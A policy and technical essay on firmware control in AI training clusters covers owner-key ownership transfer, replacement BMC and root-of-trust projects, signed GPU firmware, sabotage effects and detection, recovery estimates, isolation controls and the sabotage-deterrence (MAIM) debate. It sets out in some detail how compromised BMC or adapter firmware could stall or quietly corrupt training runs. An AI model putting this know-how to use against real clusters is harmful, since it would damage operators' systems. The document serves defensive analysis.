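OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust chip that Google helped start, takes a stricter approach. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's maker or its current owner must endorse the next owner's keys. This prevents an intruder from simply claiming a new chip, but it also gives the maker a say in who may take it over. Once in control, the owner signs the bootloader and the operating system's kernel, and can therefore replace most of the software on the chip. An owner who wants to pass the chip on can unlock it for anyone or only for a named successor. Each request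 must include a 64-bit nonce from the chip, according to OpenTitan.

Caliptra checks two signatures and gives them equal weight. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer's signature shows that the firmware is genuine, and the owner's authorises the update. Version 2.1 added ownership transfer. *Device Ownership Transfer*, also from the CHIPS Alliance, describes how the owner's keys stay in a protected file that the chip can authenticate, with no need to burn them permanently into fuses, so ownership can pass to the buyer of a second-hand machine.

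The Open Compute Project's secure boot requirements go further than a second signature and call for "complete transfer of ownership or control of the device", such as by replacing the supplier's keys with the customer's. A state should use this wording in its contracts, because a supplier could otherwise offer a veto and call it ownership. Hillier and Zhang's design does not commit Nvidia to a second signature or a transfer of ownership in its own racks, so a buyer would have to ask about each component.

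### Controllers that companies designed themselves

Oxide, an American company founded in 2019, designed its own servers without a conventional BMC. Instead, a microcontroller that Oxide calls a service processor manages power, cooling and start-up. It runs Hubris, an operating system that Oxide wrote mostly in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors common in C. Oxide published the source code of Hubris in 2021. The controller has no IPMI, graphical console or virtual disks, so attacks that depend on those functions do not apply. Oxide also replaced the usual host boot firmware.

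Oxide delivered its first racks in 2023, about four years after it started. During that time, its engineers found that the root-of-trust chip they had chosen from the Dutch company NXP contained an undocumented function that could change how its permanent code behaved. A buyer who replaces one layer still depends on the layer below. Oxide's first rack also had closed firmware in its network adapters, drives and AMD processors, and it had no GPUs.

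Google revealed its Titan chip in 2017. Titan sits between a server's boot flash and the components that read it, and checks the first code before the machine starts. In November 2019 Google and several partners announced OpenTitan, an open-source project to build a similar chip. Nuvoton, which also makes BMC chips, began producing OpenTitan chips in early 2025. Getting this one small, specialised chip from announcement to production took more than five years, with Google's money and experience behind it.

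Amazon's cloud business began moving network processing from its hosts onto separate cards in 2013. In 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, the Israeli company that designed the chips, reportedly for about $350 million. In late 2017 it introduced servers with the complete system, called Nitro. Nitro cards handle networking and storage, and a security chip on the server board prevents the host from rewriting firmware. Amazon uses its own network adapters even in its GB200 servers, though the GPUs still run Nvidia's firmware.

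These projects show that a buyer with enough money and time can replace much of the firmware and hardware. But they took four years or more, and each company controlled the design of the whole server. A state that buys finished racks can replace much less. It also can't buy Amazon's Nitro hardware to replace BlueField in its own data centre.

### How signatures closed the GPU

Volunteers have worked on Nouveau, an open driver for Nvidia GPUs, since the mid-2000s, mostly by observing how Nvidia's closed driver controls the hardware. For older GPUs, they also wrote their own firmware for some of the small internal processors, and the GPUs ran it.

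In September 2014 Nvidia introduced its second generation of Maxwell GPUs, which blocked unsigned firmware from using functions that a driver needs. Nouveau's volunteers could no longer write replacement firmware and had to wait for Nvidia to release signed files. Nvidia supplied files for basic graphics in 2016, but none that let Nouveau raise the clock speed of desktop cards. Many cards therefore stayed near their low startup speed and ran far slower than with Nvidia's driver.

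Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, let Nouveau load GSP-RM, the closed program that manages the GPU, and set the speed through it on GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards. Volunteers regained normal performance after more than nine years, but only by running Nvidia's signed firmware. The change did not help cards from the generations between Maxwell and Turing.

A state would face the same barrier on an H100 or a GB200, where each stage of the start-up sequence checks the next. The state could run its own program only if Nvidia signed it or added an owner's key, or if the state obtained a leaked key or exploited a flaw in the checking code. A flaw would be a poor basis for a national project, because the state would have to leave it open on its own machines, where attackers could use it too.

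Even if the chip accepted firmware signed with the state's key, writing a replacement for GSP-RM would be an enormous job. The replacement would have to carry out every driver command that the cluster uses, and Nvidia has not published most of the hardware documentation needed to write it. GSP-RM also manages power, so mistakes could damage chips as well as slow them down. Making small, specific corrections to Nvidia's source code would be far more realistic, but would require Nvidia's cooperation.

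### Network adapters

An independent project has fully replaced the firmware of a network chip, Broadcom's BCM5719. The chip is on the board of the Talos II, an American workstation for people who want to run as little closed firmware as possible. Around 2019 Hugo Landau reverse-engineered the original firmware and wrote a description of what it did. Evan Lojewski then wrote new firmware from that description, without using Broadcom's code. Splitting the work this way reduces the risk of a copyright claim.

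The replacement worked because the BCM5719 did not require signed firmware. The chip is also fairly simple, with ports that run at one gigabit per second. A ConnectX-7 runs at up to 400 gigabits per second and also handles remote DMA. It accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so it would reject a replacement written the same way.

BlueField cards are slightly more open, because an owner can install a different Linux system on their main processors, but the adapter firmware beneath it still comes from Nvidia. Amazon avoided the problem by designing its own card. A state could in principle buy adapters from a supplier that accepted the state's key, but it would then have to make them work with Nvidia's software at the speed a large training run needs.

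A buyer that did what Meta did with the BMC and what Amazon did with the network cards would have replaced three of the ten compute-tray components in Nvidia's firmware list, or four if it also replaced the BMC's root of trust. The remaining components would include the GPU, the HMC and the boot firmware.

### China's own hardware

China has gone further than any other country in trying to replace the imported parts all at once. For the BMC, Huawei started openUBMC, an open-source alternative to OpenBMC. By May 2025 Henan Kunlun Technology, a Chinese server maker, was showing it in commercial use on machines with Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips (openUBMC, 2025). Two months later the project held a meeting with more than 30 companies and reported nearly 20 commercial versions in cloud services, finance and public utilities (openUBMC, 2025). Both reports come from the project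 itself, and neither gives the number of servers.

The licence allows anyone to copy, change and distribute the code, so another government could use it too. According to openUBMC (2026), the March 2026 release builds for the 1712, apparently a BMC chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. A server running this code on that chip would not need AMI's software or an ASPEED chip.

A second Chinese community, OurBMC, aims to build what it calls a self-reliant set of BMC hardware and software. Its members include companies, universities and individual programmers. Having two projects protects China against the failure of one, though it also divides the available engineers.

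These projects do not remove foreign firmware from the rest of the server. The June 2026 release of openUBMC added support for network cards from three Chinese makers and for a Mellanox card (openUBMC, 2026). The March release supports Nvidia's ConnectX-7. A Chinese controller can therefore manage an adapter whose firmware only Nvidia can sign.

#### The cost in computing power

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, but they need much more electricity for the same work. In April 2025, the research company SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia GB200 rack but drew about four times as much electricity. Because China has abundant energy, it can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

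The supply of chips is harder to increase. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026), Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. American and allied export controls limit the equipment that Chinese factories can buy to catch up.

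The chips are nevertheless good enough for serious commercial use. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, which is strong evidence that the chips can run a finished model for its users. Training a new model is more demanding, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Ascend chips and had returned to Nvidia for training. The hardware and software have both improved since then, so that failure is weak evidence about what Huawei's chips can do now.

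China has therefore accepted a real loss of computing power to gain control over the signing keys. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the United States is to cut China off or commit sabotage.

### What other states could do

The United States has the strongest position. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips there, and the government could require access to source code, or a key of its own, as a condition of a large contract. It could also fund a replacement for the imported BMC, since American companies have already designed substitutes. It would still depend on factories in Taiwan for many of the most advanced chips, although TSMC now makes some in Arizona.

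Europe has few options for GPUs but better ones for management controllers. Oxide's service processor runs on an ordinary microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, a European company with its own factories, so a replacement can be made without the most advanced chipmaking. Europe also has firmware specialists such as 9elements.

A state with neither chip designers nor factories can replace the software on some controllers and choose whose hardware it depends on. The most practical first step would be to buy storage and administration servers that allow complete transfer of ownership, and to pay a specialist team to build and maintain OpenBMC for them. For the GPU racks, the state could ask Nvidia for control of the BMC and a second signature on all other firmware. A single small buyer would probably get neither, but several governments placing a joint order would have a better chance and could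 share engineers and test machines.

Such a state could also buy from two suppliers. If it put half its computing power in Nvidia clusters and half in AMD ones, a flaw or hidden function in one company's GPUs would leave the other half running. But both companies are subject to American law, so an American cut-off could affect both. Replacing one of them with Huawei would spread that risk better, if Huawei had chips to spare, but the state would then depend partly on a company that Chinese law requires to cooperate with intelligence work. With any two suppliers, the state would also have to maintain two sets of software and could not easily combine both halves for one large training run.

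### Whether open or domestic firmware is safer

OpenBMC and openUBMC both had serious flaws in 2026, although their source code was public. Chinese engineers built openUBMC partly to make their country more secure, but its June 2026 release, version 26.06, contained the shared SNMP key that Moore found in Huawei's software. Shared keys are one of the oldest mistakes in the field. This one has administrator rights, so someone who has it can reset the system and reach its upgrade functions.

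Moore's results don't suggest that national origin makes BMC software cleaner. The confirmed findings include 12 for H3C and 9 for Huawei, both Chinese companies, compared with 12 for Dell, 9 for Supermicro and 8 for HPE. These totals are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they also depend on how much of each company's firmware Moore could open and test.

The best argument for open code is that owners can fix a flaw themselves once someone finds it. An owner of openUBMC can search the source code for the shared key, remove it, build a new image and install it within days, while an owner of closed firmware has to wait for the supplier. But this works only if the board accepts the owner's image and the owner has a team that can build and test one. Otherwise, the owner of open firmware can study the flaw but still has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

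Contributors can also plant deliberate flaws in open projects. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor into Linux machines in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the maintainers' trust. Freund noticed the problem because logins took about half a second longer than usual. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged releases, so someone who read only the public repository would have missed it. A state that builds OpenBMC should therefore start from the repository and check every outside component the build downloads.

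Domestic hardware removes the danger that a foreign government will order the supplier to attack or cut off its customer. It does not stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an engineer at the domestic company or finding an accidental flaw. It can also mean fewer people use and examine the code. A state that wrote BMC firmware only for its own cluster would have to find nearly all the mistakes itself. Canopy's developers avoid some of this work by merging OpenBMC's latest changes every week and sending their own fixes back.

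## Sabotage through firmware and the limits of isolation

An attacker who controls firmware in a training cluster can stop the machines far more easily than corrupt the work unnoticed. Researchers have demonstrated several kinds of damage on single servers, and the iLOBleed attackers wiped disks in real organisations. No public report describes firmware sabotage of an AI training run.

| Effect | Layer | Evidence |
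|---|---|---|
| Wiping disks | BMC | Demonstrated in real attacks |
| Disabling a server so that it no longer starts | BMC | Demonstrated on a test server; researchers claim it could work across a fleet |
| Destroying a processor with excess voltage | BMC and voltage regulators | Demonstrated on test hardware |
| Endless restarts across a fleet | BMC | Claim by Eclypsium |
| Slowing hosts through power or heat limits | BMC | The commands exist; their use against a training run is speculative |
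| Overheating machines by turning down the cooling | BMC | Speculative; chips normally slow down or switch off first |
| Slowing the network | Adapters, DPUs, switches | Speculative |
| Stealing keys from a host's memory | BMC | Demonstrated on HPE's iLO 4 |
| Stealing a whole model | Adapters, DPUs, BMC | Speculative |
| Quietly corrupting results | GPUs, adapters | Speculative |

In 2018 Eclypsium installed malicious firmware on a test server's BMC. The firmware erased the host's boot firmware and then parts of the BMC's own, and the server no longer started. In 2023 Zitai Chen and David Oswald of the University of Birmingham used a Supermicro board's management bus to raise a processor's voltage until the chip failed permanently. A technician can restore erased firmware from a clean copy but has to replace a destroyed processor.

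The claim about endless restarts concerns the MegaRAC header flaw. In SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, Eclypsium describes how an attacker could use one BMC to send commands to all the others on the same management segment and keep every machine rebooting. The company warns of "indefinite, unrecoverable downtime" until the owner sets the devices up again. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and "unrecoverable" seems too strong, since operators could disconnect the management network and cut the power. But the attack uses little beyond ordinary BMC functions. Moore found that the firmware of 24 out of 25 product lines lets Operator accounts, which rank below administrator, control the host's power.

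An attacker needs even less access to slow a cluster. Six vendors' BMCs can limit an AMD processor's power, and all six list the commands for this at the ordinary User level, though Moore cautions that a device may enforce stricter rules than its firmware lists. In most large training runs, all the nodes wait for the slowest one at every step, so an attacker who slows one node by 20 percent can slow the whole job by almost as much until someone finds and removes that node.

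### Why quiet corruption is harder

In a common form of training, many groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model. Each group works out from its own share of the data how the model's parameters should change, and the cluster averages the results. If there are N groups and hostile firmware adds an error e to one group's result, the average moves by only:

e / N

With 1,000 groups, the error shrinks to a thousandth. Small random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of steps. A large error usually causes a jump in the training loss, a measure of the model's mistakes that researchers watch throughout a run. They can then go back to a saved copy of the model and replace the node. To do lasting harm, the attacker needs small errors that keep pushing in a harmful direction, and must know which numbers belong to which part of the model. That arrangement changes whenever engineers resize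 the model or divide it differently among the GPUs.

A network adapter is better placed to sabotage training than a single GPU. Clusters often add up results from groups of GPUs by passing running totals around a ring of nodes. If an adapter alters a running total, every node receives the same wrong sum, so the copies of the model stay identical and comparing them doesn't reveal the change. If it alters the sum after the addition is finished, some copies differ from the rest, and comparing their hashes exposes the change.

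Faulty chips already cause silent data corruption, which means wrong answers with no error message. Google's engineers expected it to affect the training of their first Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft American guidance, lists silent data corruption among the threats to AI data centres. These natural faults make sabotage somewhat harder to recognise, but they have also given large AI companies a reason to build tools that look for wrong answers.

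Chen and Oswald showed that lowering a processor's voltage could make it miscalculate. An attacker can therefore cause errors by lowering the voltage through a management bus, but it is much harder to choose errors that damage a model in a particular way.

One defence is to repeat some training steps on other machines and compare the results. If an operator repeats a random fraction q of the steps and an attacker corrupts k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

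1 − (1 − q)^k

Repeating 1 percent of the steps on a second set of machines gives a 95 percent chance of catching an attacker who corrupts 300 steps. This works only if the software produces exactly the same result each time, which can slow it down. The second set of machines also has to be free of the same hostile firmware, or both sets could produce the same wrong answer. Using another supplier's chips avoids that problem, but they round numbers slightly differently, so a small deliberate error could pass as a rounding difference.

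Operators notice an outage within minutes, but they might not discover corruption until after months of training, when they could no longer tell which saved copies of the model were sound. An attacker who kept corruption hidden that long would therefore waste far more computing time than one who switched the machines off.

### How long recovery would take

Suppose an attacker has disabled every compute tray in a 100,000-GPU cluster, each tray needs 30 minutes of hands-on repair, and 50 technicians work at once. The repair time is:

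25,000 trays × 0.5 hours ÷ 50 technicians = 250 hours

That is about ten and a half days of round-the-clock work, which would require about 210 people on 40-hour weeks. A single team of 50 working eight-hour shifts would take more than six weeks. If each tray took an hour instead of 30 minutes, repairs would take 500 hours. Repairing the 12,500 switch trays at 30 minutes each would add another 125 hours.

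Training can restart on part of the cluster before the last tray is back. If trays return at a steady rate and the job can use them immediately, the project loses about 125 hours of the full cluster's work. It also loses any training done since the last saved copy of the model. If the attacker wiped the saved copies too, the project could lose the entire run, so at least one recent copy should be on storage that no BMC in the cluster can reach.

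Reinstalling firmware remotely is much faster if the controllers still respond. NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware* estimates the time for each program in a GB200 switch tray:

| Program | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| BMC | 12 minutes |
| FPGA | 2 minutes |
| Boot firmware | 4 minutes |
| CPLDs | 10 minutes |
| NVOS | 10 minutes |
| Roots of trust, two updates | 15 seconds each |

Updating a switch tray takes 38.5 minutes in total, followed by a power cycle. If the operator updates 500 trays at a time, all 12,500 take about 16 hours plus restarts, compared with 125 hours by hand. Sending the files over the network may add to this time. The NVOS file alone is 2.3 gigabytes, so one server with a ten-gigabit connection would need more than six hours to send it to every tray.

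The remote method needs a working BMC, however, so an attacker who wanted a long outage would disable the BMCs. NVIDIA's list of errors includes a BMC that the update tool cannot contact or log in to. An implant could also pretend to accept the new image, as iLOBleed did. The operator first has to find out how the attacker got in, or the repaired machines could fail again the same day. The operator should then check the trays through attestation before reconnecting them.

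Broken hardware changes the estimate most. A state that keeps 2 percent of its compute trays as spares has 500 of them. That is enough if an attacker destroys 1 percent of the cluster's trays, but if the attacker destroys 10 percent, the state is 2,000 trays short. It could keep training with 92 percent of its GPUs while it waited for more trays, which would arrive only if the supplier's government allowed the order. Spares already running in the cluster save time after ordinary faults, but the same attack could disable them, so some should stay disconnected in storage. Technicians need to update those before use.

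### Controls for firmware that nobody can verify

Since a state cannot fully verify this firmware, it has to limit what a compromised device can reach. The table shows how well the main controls protect against the three risks.

| Control | Accidental flaws | Tampering | Hostile official release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate management network for each group | Limits how far an intruder gets | Same | Little help if every device already has the function |
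| IPMI and local channel off | Removes many routes in | Removes routes for installing an implant | Little help |
| Limits on memory access | Contains a compromised BMC or adapter | Same | Same, but no help against GPU firmware |
| Outbound traffic blocked | Hinders theft and remote control | Same | Same, but timed sabotage still works |
| Staged updates | Catch some faulty releases but delay fixes | Little help | Catch functions that act early |
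| Mixed suppliers | Limit the share of machines with one flaw | Limit the reach of one implant | Limit the share one supplier can disable |

On 14 June 2023, NSA and CISA published a joint guide to protecting BMCs (NSA, 2023). Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes much of it. The guide advises owners to put BMCs on their own virtual network (a VLAN, which shares cables with other networks but keeps its traffic separate) and to restrict which machines may contact them. In the same week, CISA ordered federal agencies to take any management interface off the internet, or restrict access to it, within 14 days of discovering it.

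If all BMCs share a single VLAN, they can still contact each other, which is all the restart attack requires. Moore advises giving each BMC its own segment, but this is impractical with ordinary VLANs in a very large cluster. The standard allows only 4,094 VLANs on one network, and a 100,000-GPU cluster has about 112,000 management controllers. One VLAN per rack would fit within that limit. An intruder in one BMC could then directly reach about 80 other controllers instead of 112,000, and switches that block traffic between neighbouring ports could reduce that number further.

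The administration servers still have to reach every group, so an attacker who takes over one of them gets around the separation. Cloudflare, an American company that runs servers in hundreds of cities, restricts this route by making each management network reachable only within its own data centre and requiring administrators to log in through designated intermediate machines, according to Chamorro and Weekly in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*.

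Moore ranks turning off IPMI first among six priorities and disabling the local command channel second. Cloudflare keeps the local channel because it needs it for updates and monitoring, but limits which programs on the host can use it. That is a reasonable compromise for a company that controls all the software on its hosts. On a research cluster, an intruder with administrator rights on the host could probably remove limits that the host enforces, so the BMC should do the blocking.

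The IOMMU can confine a hostile BMC or network adapter, but it does not protect against hostile GPU firmware, because the GPU needs access to the model and the training data to run the computation.

#### Blocking outbound traffic

The NSA and CISA guide advises blocking BMCs' internet access and, if a BMC needs it for an update, allowing only that traffic during the download. A state can apply the same rule to the whole cluster. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them hard to copy out secretly. If all outbound links together carry at most one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days, even with no other traffic. Passwords and small but valuable pieces of research would still get through in seconds.

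A data diode is stricter because it typically has an optical transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data cannot travel back whatever the firmware on either side does. With a diode that only lets data in, operators can bring in training data and updates but cannot monitor the cluster from outside, and they need a separate, supervised way to bring out the finished model. These measures do not stop sabotage set to start on a certain date.

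#### Staged updates and mixed suppliers

With staged updates, the operator installs a release on perhaps 1 percent of the trays, waits, and continues with larger groups. This catches releases that fail early. The first group should also stay ahead of the others in running hours. The Nvidia fault that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days would then have appeared in that group first, as would a hostile function that counted hours. The operator can also set some test machines' clocks several months forward to look for functions that activate on a certain date. Both tests would probably miss a trigger that responds to a particular calculation or to a cluster's full size.

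Using several suppliers limits the damage from anything the other controls miss and also gives the operator independent machines on which to repeat calculations. But a state with a small security team may be safer with one set of machines that it understands well.

#### Noticing that something is wrong

The NSA and CISA guide recommends collecting BMC firmware on a schedule, checking it for unexpected changes, and moving sensitive work to machines that can audit the firmware. It also advises patching and restricting unused BMCs, since someone may connect one by accident.

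Cloudflare records logins, power changes and firmware updates on all its BMCs. When it learned that some of its Quanta servers still had the Pantsdown flaw, it checked these logs for intrusions and found none. Logs are better evidence if they are sent straight to another machine, because an implant can falsify new entries but cannot change those already sent.

### Patching or refusing updates

A state that refuses updates avoids any hostile function in them but is left with every flaw they would have fixed. The NSA and CISA guide recommends checking for BMC updates monthly or quarterly, but even a monthly check might be too slow for a flaw like the one in MegaRAC, which CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to address. A state that spends two months reviewing each release would miss that deadline by more than a month.

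Some updates are also hard to undo. Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*, which promotes Eclypsium's products, reports that Nvidia does not support returning certain Hopper systems to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once they run 1.8.0 or later. It also reports a fault in release 1.6.0 that could make a GPU lose its connection to the host during start-up. An owner who froze the firmware at 1.6.0 as a precaution would have kept that fault.

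Whether to install firmware updates promptly or hold them back depends on which attackers the state fears most. In normal times, far more attackers can exploit a published flaw than can sign a malicious release, so prompt patching is usually the better choice. The case for holding updates back is stronger if relations with the supplier's government are close to breaking down.

Isolation makes the choice easier because it gives the operator time to review a fix before installing it. If the flaw is in IPMI and IPMI is off, the fix can wait for a full review. The same applies to a flaw in a network card's virtual functions if no user has access to one. If the operator cannot block access to a flaw, it should install the fix on a small group of trays within days and review the new image while that group runs.

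### Security standards for AI data centres

Owners have had little official guidance written for such clusters. IAPS, an American think tank, consulted 21 experts and found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. It recommended developing one in phases, starting with current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's survey of existing standards, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, lists sabotage during training and attacks on firmware among the threats such a standard needs to address.

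*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published for NIST in July 2026, treats BMCs and the host's boot firmware as separate threats. It covers the computing environment and leaves the supply chain, staff, power and cooling to other work. That scope works well for accidental flaws, but a malicious official firmware release arrives through the supply chain, so a cluster could follow all of the draft's advice and remain exposed to its supplier. The public comment period ended on 25 September.

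RAND, an American research organisation, has had the most influence on the higher levels of protection. In 2024 it proposed five security levels for AI models. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and Level 5 should plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes talks on a RAND standard for Level 3 and on a separate task force's requirements for Level 5.

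*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) describes a Level 5 design with strict partitions, data diodes and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a centre now. But the design is for running finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. Training staff change their software constantly and replace failed parts every day, so a state could more easily use this design to protect a finished model than to protect the cluster that trains it.

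### What firmware adds to the deterrence debate

Some strategists think AI projects should remain open to sabotage. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. States would threaten to sabotage such a project, and fear of sabotage could hold all of them back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The measures they proposed escalate from spying and covert sabotage to missile strikes on data centres.

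*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states can already carry out this threat, because security at most AI laboratories is lax, data centres are too large to hide and the hardware supply chain is fragile. The weaknesses in BMC firmware support this claim. A firmware attack need not kill anyone, and the victim might mistake it for a fault, so it would carry much less risk of war than a missile strike.

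The most damaging objection, from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues, is that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project an enemy destroys, so it might as well continue and hope its project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still steer a rival away from the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, and can force it to spend money on protection.

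The recovery estimate strengthens this objection for firmware. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as successful only if it delays the rival by at least six months. A delay that long would take about 17 outages of 250 hours, and the victim would improve its defences after each one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. Firmware could cause a six-month delay if it corrupted a long training run unnoticed, or if it destroyed many boards and the supplier's government then blocked replacements. The second seems more feasible, but only the United States could do it to most Nvidia customers.

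Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise their case, retaliation would be less reliable and the victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on disrupting a project in advance, so it requires neither retaliation nor a known attacker. This answers the objection for disruption, but they also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a rival that blames faulty firmware will not know it has been warned.

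Deterrence also requires the rival to believe the threat, but a state that proves it has a firmware implant shows the rival what to remove. Nuclear powers, by contrast, can parade their missiles without making them useless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* examines what the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Firmware implants do poorly on one of these conditions, the need for a believable threat.

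Bluffing might work better than actual sabotage. Delaney notes that China could plant backdoors in American training runs or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then not trust its own models for military use. Closed firmware makes such a claim hard to disprove. The claim would still need some support, such as a real intrusion elsewhere, since a rival that could stop a project with words alone would already have done so.

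Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more at about 25 percent. This is the product of three estimates: 70 percent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, 60 percent that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Firmware access mostly affects the second estimate. It makes an attack easier to order but, for the reasons above, less likely to cause a long delay.

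The debate also affects how well a state should protect its cluster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore lists "don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies for people who favour MAIM. A government is unlikely to leave its BMCs open to preserve deterrence, because the same flaws would let in criminals and other intelligence services.

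According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a system based on sabotage needs AI projects to be secure enough that non-state groups can't steal the models, but open enough that states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Ordinary firmware flaws don't meet this requirement, because non-state groups can exploit them too. A supplier's signing key comes closer, since it can keep thieves out while giving the government that controls the supplier a way in. But for Nvidia's machines that is always the US government, so the vulnerability would not be mutual.
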